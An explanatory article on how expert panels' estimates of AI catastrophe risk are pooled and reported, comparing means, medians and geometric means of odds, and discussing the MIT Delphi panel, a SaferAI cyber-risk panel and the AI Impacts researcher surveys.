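# Individual expert judgments or one panel number: how estimates of AI risk are reported

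## What a panel can publish: one figure, a spread, or each expert's answer

Expert elicitation is a systematic way of turning experts' judgments about uncertain quantities into probabilities, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation*. Analysts have used it in fields as different as nuclear safety and terrorism studies. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, asking panels how likely it is that AI systems will help someone build a weapon, escape human control or cause deaths on a large scale.

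The organiser of an expert panel receives many answers to each question and has to decide what to publish. The shortest option is a panel number, a single figure that represents the whole group. The organiser can add the spread, which is how much the experts' answers differ, or publish every answer, with or without names. This choice determines what outsiders can check and may affect what the experts are willing to say.

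### Why the estimates rest on judgment

Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophes against past cases, as an insurer can test a flood model against flood records, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and sorted the possible inputs to a risk estimate into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. Experiments can show that an AI system is able to write working malware, but they reveal little about how often criminals would use it or how much damage it would do. Incident records are patchy and often leave out what part AI played. Risk estimates therefore rely on expert judgment to fill these gaps. Jackson and colleagues regard this as partly a stopgap for weak testing methods, and they warn that experts themselves struggle to give informed answers without data to start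 from.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, explain that a probability such as 5 percent can be read as a relative frequency (it rains on 5 days in 100 like this one) or as a degree of belief. Only the second reading fits a catastrophe that can happen only once, because such an event has no frequency. An expert who puts its probability at 5 percent means roughly that 19 to 1 against would be fair odds. No single outcome can prove her wrong, since a 5 percent event usually doesn't happen but sometimes does. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, accordingly treats such judgments as an addition to other evidence.

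Experts can also state how unsure they are, for example by giving a range of dates or damages. This differs from the spread, though the two are easy to confuse in published figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The span from 2028 to 2034 reflects the typical panellist's own uncertainty about timing, not the range of opinion on the panel, which could be unanimous or badly divided and still produce those three medians.

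### Three ways to turn ten answers into one

Pooling means using a rule to combine several experts' estimates into one. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90 percent.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten, or 17.9 percent. Because the number of experts is even, the median is halfway between the two middle answers when they are put in order. Those are 2 and 5 percent, so the median is 3.5 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser first converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so that 20 percent becomes 0.25. The organiser then multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root, which gives a result *G* of about 0.041. Converting this back to a probability with *G*/(1 + *G*) gives a pooled probability of about 3.9 percent.

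All three rules count every expert equally. An organiser can also use performance weighting, which gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

Changing a few answers shows how differently the rules behave:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten as given | 17.9% | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Without the expert at 90 | 9.9% | 2% | 2.2% |
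| The four highest all say 5 instead | 2.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| One expert at 0.1 says 0.001 instead | 17.9% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The expert at 90 percent accounts for half of the mean. If the eight lowest experts had all said zero, the mean would still be 14 percent. The median does not change if the four highest answers are lowered to 5 percent, because it depends only on the order of the answers and the values in the middle. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between very low answers, which barely affect the mean. Moving one expert from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand cuts the geometric mean by more than a third. A single answer of exactly zero makes it zero, whatever the other nine experts said, unless one of them said 100 percent, in which case it is undefined.

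The right rule for combining experts' estimates is disputed. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1 and 10 percent and a reader who doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2 percent. If the reader thinks that exactly one expert is right, and that both are equally likely to be the one, the laws of probability lead to the mean.

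A different advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that the organiser can pool before or after new evidence arrives and get the same result, provided the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. The evidence then multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, which multiplies their geometric mean by that factor too. One objection is that the evidence should also change how far each expert is trusted, since some will have expected it and others not, so keeping the weights equal throws information away. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports a proof by the statistician Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can meet two consistency conditions that both look reasonable. The organiser therefore has to choose a rule, and in the example the choice changes the headline figure by a factor of five.

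Someone who sees only "17.9 percent" cannot tell these ten experts from ten who all said about 18, or from nine who said just under 10 and one who said 90. They also cannot tell that seven of the ten put the risk below the published figure. Someone who sees only "3.5 percent" cannot tell whether anyone on the panel is seriously alarmed, and "3.9 percent" could be heavily influenced by one expert who thinks the whole idea absurd. None of the three figures shows that the highest answer is 900 times the lowest, and none matches an answer any of the ten gave.

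### From a bare figure to named answers

Most people see these estimates only as a group figure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would, within five years, gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions, and credited the estimate to the experts in an MIT study. A reader who stops there cannot know whether the 272 experts clustered around 20 percent or split between much higher and much lower estimates.

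Readers learn more about the experts' answers if the organiser adds the spread to the group figure, either as quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) or as a chart. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the results page for the same study, has charts of the experts' probability distributions as well as panel means. For the ten experts above, the quartiles are 0.5 and 20 percent. These show wide disagreement, but they would be the same if the two highest answers were 21 and 22 percent instead of 50 and 90.

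If the organiser publishes the individual answers without names, readers can spot an outlier at 90%, look for clusters, and apply whichever pooling rule they prefer. If each expert also has a consistent label, such as "Expert 4", readers can link that person's answers across questions or to a repeat of the survey a year later. Publishing names reveals the most, because readers can then compare each estimate with the expert's employer, published work and earlier forecasts.

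A recorded dissent is a disagreement published beside a group conclusion, with its reasons and usually its author's name. It is separate from this scale because it can accompany any of these forms. For example, a panel could publish only its median of 3.5 percent and a page in which the member who estimated 90 percent explains why they think the others are wrong.

### Visible, linkable, attributable

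Discussions of anonymity tend to conflate three properties. An answer is visible if readers can see it as one person's answer. Answers are linkable if readers can tell that the same person gave them. An answer is attributable if it appears under its author's name.

A panel can publish every answer without showing which ones came from the same expert. This matters once a survey has a second question or a second date. If the ten experts answer again a year later and the list of numbers is identical, perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps the expert at 90 dropped to 0.1 and one of those at 0.1 jumped to 90. Labelling each expert's answers would show which happened. Readers also need linked answers to spot an expert who has mistakenly given a catastrophe a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

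Linkable answers need not be attributable. O'Hagan's paper gives the example of SHELF, a protocol in which experts write down private judgments, discuss them and then settle on a group distribution. The records of a SHELF workshop name everyone who took part but identify the individual judgments only by letters, so a reader learns, as O'Hagan puts it, "what was said but not who said it".

O'Hagan's example is a 2014 workshop that he ran with five experts on long-term illness among people over 85 in Britain, with some details altered for illustration. The group gave a probability of 0.2 that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4 percent. The individual answers, labelled by letter instead of name, show that only one expert had privately put the probability below 0.25. O'Hagan recalls that the experts had reasons for the lower group figure, but the record omits them, and he concedes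 that a reader will rightly wonder whether the result is defensible. Readers need the individual answers to notice this problem, but they don't need the experts' names.

The letters only partly protect the experts' anonymity. When a panel has five members and their names are public, a colleague who knows one expert's views can often guess that expert's letter, and each additional answer linked to the letter makes guessing easier.

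An expert's willingness to be named as a panel participant is poor evidence that they would agree to have their numbers attributed to them, which is a bigger step. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* reports that, among experts on three environment and health panels, 15 preferred to be acknowledged in the report and 4 preferred to stay anonymous. They were asked about credit for taking part, not about whether they would put their names to a probability.

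### The case for pooling and the case for disclosure

The main argument for pooling is that experts' errors partly cancel. Suppose all the available evidence, properly weighed, would support a certain probability, and some experts estimate too high and others too low. If each is typically off by *s*, and a share *r* of the variance in their errors is common to all of them, the mean of *n* experts is typically off by *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). When the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to *s*/√*n*, so if ten experts are each typically off by 10 percentage points, their mean is typically off by about 3.2 percentage points. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) advises using diverse panels so that individual biases average out.

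The formula assumes that each expert's error is an amount added to or subtracted from the best estimate. For very small probabilities, experts may instead be off by a factor, such as ten. If the best estimate is 1 percent and two experts say 0.1 percent and 10 percent, the mean of their answers is about 5 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 1 percent. How well the errors cancel therefore depends on the pooling rule as well as on the panel.

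Pooling also spares readers from having to choose an expert. Hanea and colleagues cite research in which neither credentials nor peer recommendations were associated with better judgments about uncertain facts, so a reader who picks the most eminent expert may well do worse than one who takes the average. They put the useful size of a panel at roughly 5 to 12 people, because one outlier can swing the result of a smaller panel and each new member adds little to a larger one.

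There is also a practical reason to publish one figure. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call for quantitative limits on acceptable AI risk and propose calculating the risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams of connected events in which the probability of each event depends on those leading to it. An analyst has to enter a single probability at every point in the diagram, so ten experts' answers for one point have to be reduced to one number.

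The case for disclosure starts from the other term in the same formula, the errors that experts share, which averaging does not cancel. If half of the variance is common to the whole panel, the mean of ten experts is still off by 7.4 points, and the mean of a thousand by 7.1. People who work in one field, read the same papers and know one another could easily share this much of their error, and letting them discuss the question before they answer makes their answers more correlated. As O'Hagan puts it, "Two people giving the same argument doesn't make it twice as valid." Publishing the individual answers leaves a shared error in place but gives outsiders a chance to find it, especially when the reasons or affiliations come with the numbers and the low estimates turn out to have a common source.

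Publishing each expert's answer also addresses the problem that a pooled figure may represent nobody's view. O'Hagan asks of any such result, "Whose probability distribution is this?", and a distribution calculated by formula is no one's. SHELF avoids this by asking the experts to agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them all, though their own beliefs still differ. Where a panel has split into schools of thought, Hanea and colleagues note an argument for giving decision-makers a portfolio of estimates, but add that most users need a single estimate.

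Averaging experts' answers at each step of a risk model can produce an overall estimate that none of them holds. For example, an attack might need two steps. Expert A gives the first step a 90 percent chance and the second, if the first succeeds, 10 percent. Expert B gives 10 percent and 90 percent. Both therefore give the whole attack a 9 percent chance. An analyst who averages their answers for each step enters 50 percent twice, and the model returns 25 percent, nearly three times either expert's estimate. Running the model once for each expert avoids this, but the analyst has to know which answers came from the same person. If the panel publishes only an unlabelled list of answers for each step, with a 90 and a 10 in both, a reader can't rule out that one expert said 90 twice and the other 10 twice, which would make their estimates for the whole attack 81 percent and 1 percent.

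## Two Delphi studies of AI risk: the MIT panel of 272 and the SaferAI panel of nine

A Delphi study surveys experts in rounds. They first answer alone. The organiser then shows everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, so a famous professor's estimate should carry no more weight than a junior analyst's. Each expert can revise their answers before the next round, which also gives anyone who misunderstood a question a chance to correct the mistake.

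IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then make a second set of private estimates, which the organiser pools. The discussion makes the experts less anonymous, because people who talk through their numbers reveal roughly where they stand. But they still give their final answers privately, and they don't have to agree, unlike the experts in O'Hagan's SHELF workshops, who had to settle on one distribution.

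Either way, the organiser collects several answers from each expert, along with written reasons. Two recent studies of AI risk used these methods but published very different parts of what they collected.

### The MIT panel

The one-in-five estimate that Axios put at the top of its story comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and asked about 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk to qualify. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the study in effect had 24 overlapping panels. The smallest, on environmental harm, had 34 members, and the largest, on the lack of transparency in AI systems, had 163.

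For each risk, the experts each divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The points an expert gave the top level are that expert's probability of catastrophe. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

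A catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. This left a gap in the scale between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion.

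Ordinary, recurring losses can still reach the higher threshold. If an expert adds up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year is enough to reach $100 billion, and one anonymous panellist wrote that the cost of AI discrimination would be hard to keep below that rate. A 10 percent chance of "catastrophe" can therefore refer to steady economic losses as well as a mass killing. The published figures don't separate the two, because each expert gave a single set of points covering all ten areas of harm.

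Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest, at 21.5 percent, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0 percent. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5 percent and five stayed above 10, with none higher than about 12. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures for 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but used a stricter definition of catastrophe.

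They also warn against reading too much into the count of 18. They chose 10 percent only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and a small change in the wording of the scale could move a risk above or below that level. The count also doesn't give the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. Treating the 18 risks as independent would give a chance of at least 85 percent, but the risks overlap, and nobody asked the experts for that probability.

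### What the interval around 21.5 percent measures

The full published figure for dangerous capabilities is 21.5 percent [16.9, 26.4]. The brackets contain a bootstrap interval for the panel mean, not the range in which most of the experts answered. To calculate the interval, a computer assembles a new panel by picking experts at random from the real one, some more than once and others not at all, and works out the mean of their answers. It repeats this many times and reports the range that covers the middle 95 percent of those means.

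The interval therefore measures how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts. It shrinks as the panel grows, even if the members disagree as much as before. A panel four times as large would have an interval about half as wide.

The interval still gives a rough indication of the spread. It extends about 4.75 points on either side of the mean, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2.4 points. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of experts gives the standard deviation of their answers, or roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean. The study counts 120 experts on dangerous capabilities, so the standard deviation is about 27 percentage points, or about 24 if a fifth of them had dropped out.

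The answers are too spread out to be symmetrical around the mean of 21.5. No answer can be below zero, so symmetrical answers would all lie between 0 and 43, and their standard deviation could not exceed 21.5. The most likely explanation is that most experts answered below the published mean and a minority answered far above it.

Two invented panels of 120 show how little the mean and its interval settle:

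| Answers | Mean | Approximate 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 experts say 6%, 30 say 68% | 21.5% | 16.7 to 26.3% | 6% |
| 106 experts say 12%, 14 say 94% | 21.6% | 16.9 to 26.3% | 12% |

Both panels' estimates are very close to the published figures. Three quarters of the experts on the MIT panel put the risk well below 10 percent, while all of those on the SaferAI panel put it above 10 percent.

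This matters for the headline count, because the 18 risks are those with a *mean* above 10 percent. If the answers on the other risks are lopsided in the same way, a count based on medians would probably be lower, but working out how much lower requires the individual answers. Even by the mean, one of the 18 is uncertain, because false information has a probability of 12.8 percent with an interval that starts at 8.9. Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public on OSF, a repository for research materials. The risks could be recounted by median if those data include each expert's answers rather than only averages.

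Like the interval, the charts in the paper mix each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement between experts, because they show how the experts divided the 100 points on average.

The study does measure agreement on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. The team declared a consensus only if at least 90 percent of the ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60 percent matched the median exactly. (The 60 percent figure is from the main text; the supplement gives 50 percent.) The team considered such thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions and reported means instead. They acknowledge that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe, but they don't report quartiles, which would have shown the size of the disagreement.

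Averages also don't show how individual answers changed between rounds or who dropped out. In the second and third rounds, experts saw other people's comments and histograms of the group's answers. The survey form carried over each expert's earlier answers, so an estimate stayed the same unless the expert changed it. Of the 272 experts, 58 did not complete all three rounds. If answers were linked across rounds, a reader could check whether those 58 differed from the experts who stayed, and whether experts with extreme answers moved towards the middle after seeing the histograms.

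### Named authors and unnamed answers

The paper lists 188 authors with their affiliations. Five belong to the core research team, and many of the others sat on the panel. The acknowledgements name about 50 other experts, and others chose to remain anonymous. Readers can find out who most of the panellists were, but not what any of them answered. The paper reports a 21.5 percent risk from dangerous capabilities, but its co-authors may include an expert who put that risk at 1 percent and another who put it at 70 percent.

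A few individual answers are still visible because experts mentioned them in their comments. One expert wrote that they gave 70 points to substantial harm from discrimination and 30 to severe harm, and so none to catastrophe. The panel's mean for catastrophe from the same risk was above 5 percent. The excerpts have no names or labels, so readers can't tell which other comments, if any, came from this expert.

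Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that collecting responses anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the influence of these interests on the results.

Anonymity lets an employee of an AI company give an alarming estimate without the employer finding out, and it prevents anyone from using a famous name to sway the other panellists in the next round. A large panel also limits how much one answer can change the mean. In a panel of 120, an expert who says 100 percent instead of 10 raises it by less than one percentage point. Only 9 of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced systems.

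In the panel of 34 on environmental harm, however, the same change raises the mean by 2.6 points. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with pragmatic mitigations. Its estimate was about 12 percent, so a single expert could have kept it above 10.

A biased answer still counts towards the panel's average, where readers can't identify it. Anonymity can make bias easier, because experts who shade their estimates to suit an employer or a cause never have to defend them in public. A larger panel doesn't help if many panellists lean the same way. People who work on AI risk have a professional stake in the subject's importance, and the paper acknowledges that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

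Readers could test for this without learning any names if the paper broke down the estimates by type of employer, but it gives only the number of experts in each category. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though according to the paper it did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the authors work for the bank, and the paper does not state whether they took part in the survey. None of this is evidence that the results are biased, but readers have to take on trust the claim that anonymity limits the effect of competing interests.

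### The SaferAI panel

The second study had far fewer experts, and each had much more to do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues estimated how much more damage cyberattacks would do if the attackers had AI. Most of the core team worked at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management.

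Their model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. An attack has several steps that must all work, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step. The team built nine such models, each for a different type of attack. The human panel worked on only the one for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals lock up the victim's data and demand payment.

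The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They answered privately, met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again. Each question named one problem from an AI benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and asked what a given factor in the model would be if this were the hardest problem that the attackers' AI could reliably solve. Ten factors with five problems each would make 50 questions, but the team left out probabilities that were already at least 85 percent without AI.

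Experts had to answer every question with four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. According to the methodology paper by Murray and colleagues, one risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, which helps explain why so few agreed to take part.

### What the individual answers revealed

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues describe some individual answers. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which was the team's own estimate of the same factor without AI. The team suspected that the expert had ignored the baseline. Another answer was the same for every benchmark problem, whether the attackers' AI could solve only the easiest problem or also the hardest.

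A pooled figure would have hidden both. If the other eight experts had repeated the baseline, the one low answer would have lowered the mean by only about 7 percent, which would look like noise.

But neither answer is necessarily a mistake. The team built the baselines from published data and had a single specialist review each model, and some of its working notes warn that the source material is weak. An expert who went far below a baseline may have thought the baseline was wrong, and one who gave the same answer five times may have believed that AI skill hardly affects that factor. Readers would need the experts' written reasons as well as their numbers to tell an error from a disagreement.

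The team also examined whether experts were less sure of answers that were further from the group mean. For each answer, it measured the width of the expert's plausible range and the distance between the best guess and the group mean, then calculated the rank correlation between the two for each expert. A value of 1 would mean that the expert's range always widened as the distance grew, and 0 would mean no such pattern. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

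Murray and colleagues regard a high correlation as the rational response to disagreement, assuming that all the experts have the same information. An expert near 0.08 was about as confident when far from the others as when close to them. That could be overconfidence, or it could be justified if the expert knew something the others didn't. The report concedes that the whole group may be far from the truth, so the measure can't show who was right. Scale may also explain part of the correlation. Factors with large values, such as damage in dollars, tend to have both wider ranges and bigger disagreements than probabilities do, so combining the two kinds of factor in one calculation would raise everyone's correlation.

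Because the team kept the answers separate, it could also see where the experts disagreed most. They were further apart on quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than on probabilities, and the gap widened as the benchmark problems got harder. This is partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 100 percent. But the pattern suggests that better data on attackers and losses might do more to narrow the disagreement than further work on the individual steps of an attack.

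The discussion of these results refers only to "an expert" or "one expert", without a name or label, so readers can't tell whether the person who went below the baseline also gave the five identical answers. If the same person did both, that would be a reason to give this expert less weight, but if they were two different people, the questions may have been confusing.

The methodology paper includes a small test that shows more of an individual's judgment. Murray and colleagues took twelve probabilities from a cyberattack model, replaced three with false values and sent the list to a cybersecurity specialist, warning him that some of the numbers might be false. They report that he objected to all three and conclude that the review process works. His comments, which they also print, make the result less clear. He suggested 60 percent for a value they had raised from 50 to 85, and he plainly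 rejected one they had cut from 90 to 25. But on the third, which they had raised from 70 to 90, he wrote only that the estimates "feel a little high, too", which would fit a true value of 85 as well as one of 70. The test is weak evidence in any case, because it used only one reviewer and he knew what to look for.

The cyber report includes a second panel, in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered as five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Its answers also varied less than the human answers. Murray and colleagues caution that this could mean either real agreement or a lack of diversity among the five roles. The spread of such a panel is therefore a poor guide to how much human experts would disagree.

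### Why the model follows one expert at a time

The team estimated overall risk from the nine experts' answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers alone, and calculates the resulting damage.

Murray and colleagues chose this method because an expert's answers tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks AI will greatly help attackers is likely to give high estimates for most steps, and a sceptic is likely to give low ones. Averaging each step across the panel loses this pattern.

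Suppose an attack needs two steps. Expert A gives each step a 10 percent chance of success, and expert B gives each 90 percent. If an analyst averages the experts' answers for each step, both steps get 50 percent and the whole attack gets 25 percent. If the analyst instead calculates each expert's figure for the whole attack first, A's is 1 percent and B's is 81 percent, and their average is 41 percent.

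In the earlier example of a two-step attack, the answers for each step were also 10 and 90 percent, but both experts put the whole attack at 9 percent. The same answers can therefore produce an average of 9 percent or 41 percent, depending on which ones came from the same expert.

The average of the experts' results equals the product of the step averages plus the covariance. The covariance is positive if experts who give high estimates for one step tend to give high estimates for the other, and negative if they tend to give low ones. For A and B the average is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and in the earlier example it is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

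More steps make the problem worse. If an attack needs five steps, and one expert again says 10 percent for every step while the other says 90, averaging their estimates at each step and then multiplying gives about 3 percent. Multiplying each expert's own estimates and then averaging the two results gives about 30 percent. Picking a new expert at random for each step would not fix this. With two steps, half the runs would pair an answer from A with one from B and give 9 percent, which neither expert believes.

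The model uses each expert's full distribution, not just their best guess. Experts tend to give the value they think most likely as their best guess, and this differs from the mean if their range is lopsided. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If an expert thinks that a criminal group most likely makes 10 attacks a year, but could make anywhere from 5 to 60, the mean is 17.5. Averaging only the best guesses would leave out the possibility of many more attacks.

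Even when each calculation uses one expert's estimates throughout, the average can be far from every expert's view. A's 1 percent and B's 81 percent, for example, average to 41 percent. In the ransomware model, the human panel's mean for the total risk was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

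## The AI Impacts researcher surveys and what their released answers show

The MIT paper gives panel means, and the SaferAI report describes a few answers from unnamed experts. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, released individual answers, without names, from its 2023 survey of AI researchers, and outsiders have since reanalysed them. The project has run the survey four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* puts the number of respondents at 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024.

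### Who answers, and what they are asked

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, rather than selecting a panel. It used two venues until 2022 and has used six since. The respondents therefore know how AI systems are built, but many have never studied the risks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports responses from 15 percent of 18,459 working email addresses. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

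Each respondent gets one of three versions of the extinction question at random. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the general version asks how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second asks how likely it is that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The third adds a 100-year limit to the general version. In 2023, the median answers were 5, 10 and 5 percent, respectively.

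Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome in the general question, so it can't be more likely than that outcome. Yet the question about loss of control got the higher median. Because AI Impacts assigned the question versions at random, the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

All respondents also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of highly advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5 percent, and AI Impacts concludes that the finding holds across different wordings. But in 2023, the mean was 9 percent for "extremely bad" and 16.2 percent for the general extinction question, even though "extremely bad" is the broader category. People may assign an outcome a lower probability when they have to weigh it against four others. The medians don't show this difference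 because most people answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5 percent even when many of the answers change.

### How the 5 percent spread

The median for "extremely bad" had already been 5 percent in 2016 and 2022, but the 2023 survey was much larger and attracted wide coverage. Gizmodo's headline, "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction", left out disempowerment. The article's first sentence gave 5 percent as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the question about control had a median of 10 percent. IFLScience called the 5 percent the "mean prediction", but it was the median, and the actual mean was more than three times as high. TIME's article *Katja Grace* was more careful and reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, which a median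 of 5 percent supports.

The released answers vary widely, and a single figure leaves that out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used the 1,321 answers to the general question. They ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with the middle 90 percent of them between 0 and 70 and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Because there were so many respondents, a 95 percent interval for the mean would cover only about 15 to 17.4 percent, so an interval like the one in the MIT paper would make this group look close to agreement.

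Kauk asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 percent of the models' explanations. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published estimates, and warns that they may "convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans".

### The 2024 survey

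AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

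On the general question, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The median had doubled in a year, while the mean had risen by only about two points. Other figures in Portfolio's article help explain why the median jumped. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 percent. If 49 percent had done so, the median would have been below 10 percent, and it could have been as low as 5 percent because many people gave that answer.

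A small difference in who responds could have the same effect. Suppose people who put the risk at 10 percent or more are *k* times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. The odds that a respondent belongs to this group are then *k* times too high, and dividing by *k* gives the true odds. If *k* is only 1.05, the 51 percent falls to just under 50. A commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* considers a threefold effect in the 2023 data, which would mean the true share giving 10 percent or more was about 20 percent instead of about 40. The commenter finds an effect that large implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is therefore much more secure than the doubling of the median.

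The commentator Richard Hanania gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles in the 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent. Portfolio's figures match the upper two, since the median was 10 percent, and 26 percent of respondents gave at least 25 percent. Hanania is the only source for the 1 percent figure, which would mean that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less. He describes the outcome as extinction or extreme disempowerment, which could refer to either the general question or all three versions combined.

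Other figures in the news that autumn are easy to mistake for these. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) traces a widely discussed 10 percent to Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. That is one person's estimate, and it covers a narrower outcome over a fixed period. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The survey appears to be a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and is unrelated to AI Impacts.

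### Reanalysing the forecasts of full automation

The surveys also ask in two ways when machines will outperform human workers at everything. One question is about every *task*, and the other is about every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, the pooled probability reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

Another difference in wording affects the answers to both questions. Half of the respondents name the years by which they expect a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the other half give probabilities for three set dates. For tasks, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50 percent chance in 20 years. In the second group, the median probability was 30 percent at 20 years and did not reach 50 percent until 40 years.

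To get a single date, AI Impacts fitted a curve of probability over time to each respondent's three answers, then took the mean of the curves in each year. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) made four changes to this analysis and rated how much each one mattered and how sure he was that it was an improvement.

The first change was to show the middle half of the individual curves as a shaded band, which requires having each respondent's answers. Earlier charts had shown a few dozen curves picked at random and a narrow interval for the mean. The band shows that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. A band covering 95 percent of the curves would have filled almost the whole chart. The change leaves the estimated dates the same, but Adamczewski rates its effect on understanding as high and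 is more confident in it than in any of the other changes.

He then combined the task and occupation questions, giving them equal weight. He argues that when the results are published separately, readers can choose either one, and in practice they choose the earlier date. Of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six reported only the task result, none reported only the occupation result, one reported both, and 13 reported neither. AI Impacts' own *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had also given only the date for tasks, 2059, and acknowledged that leaving out the occupation answers biased the result.

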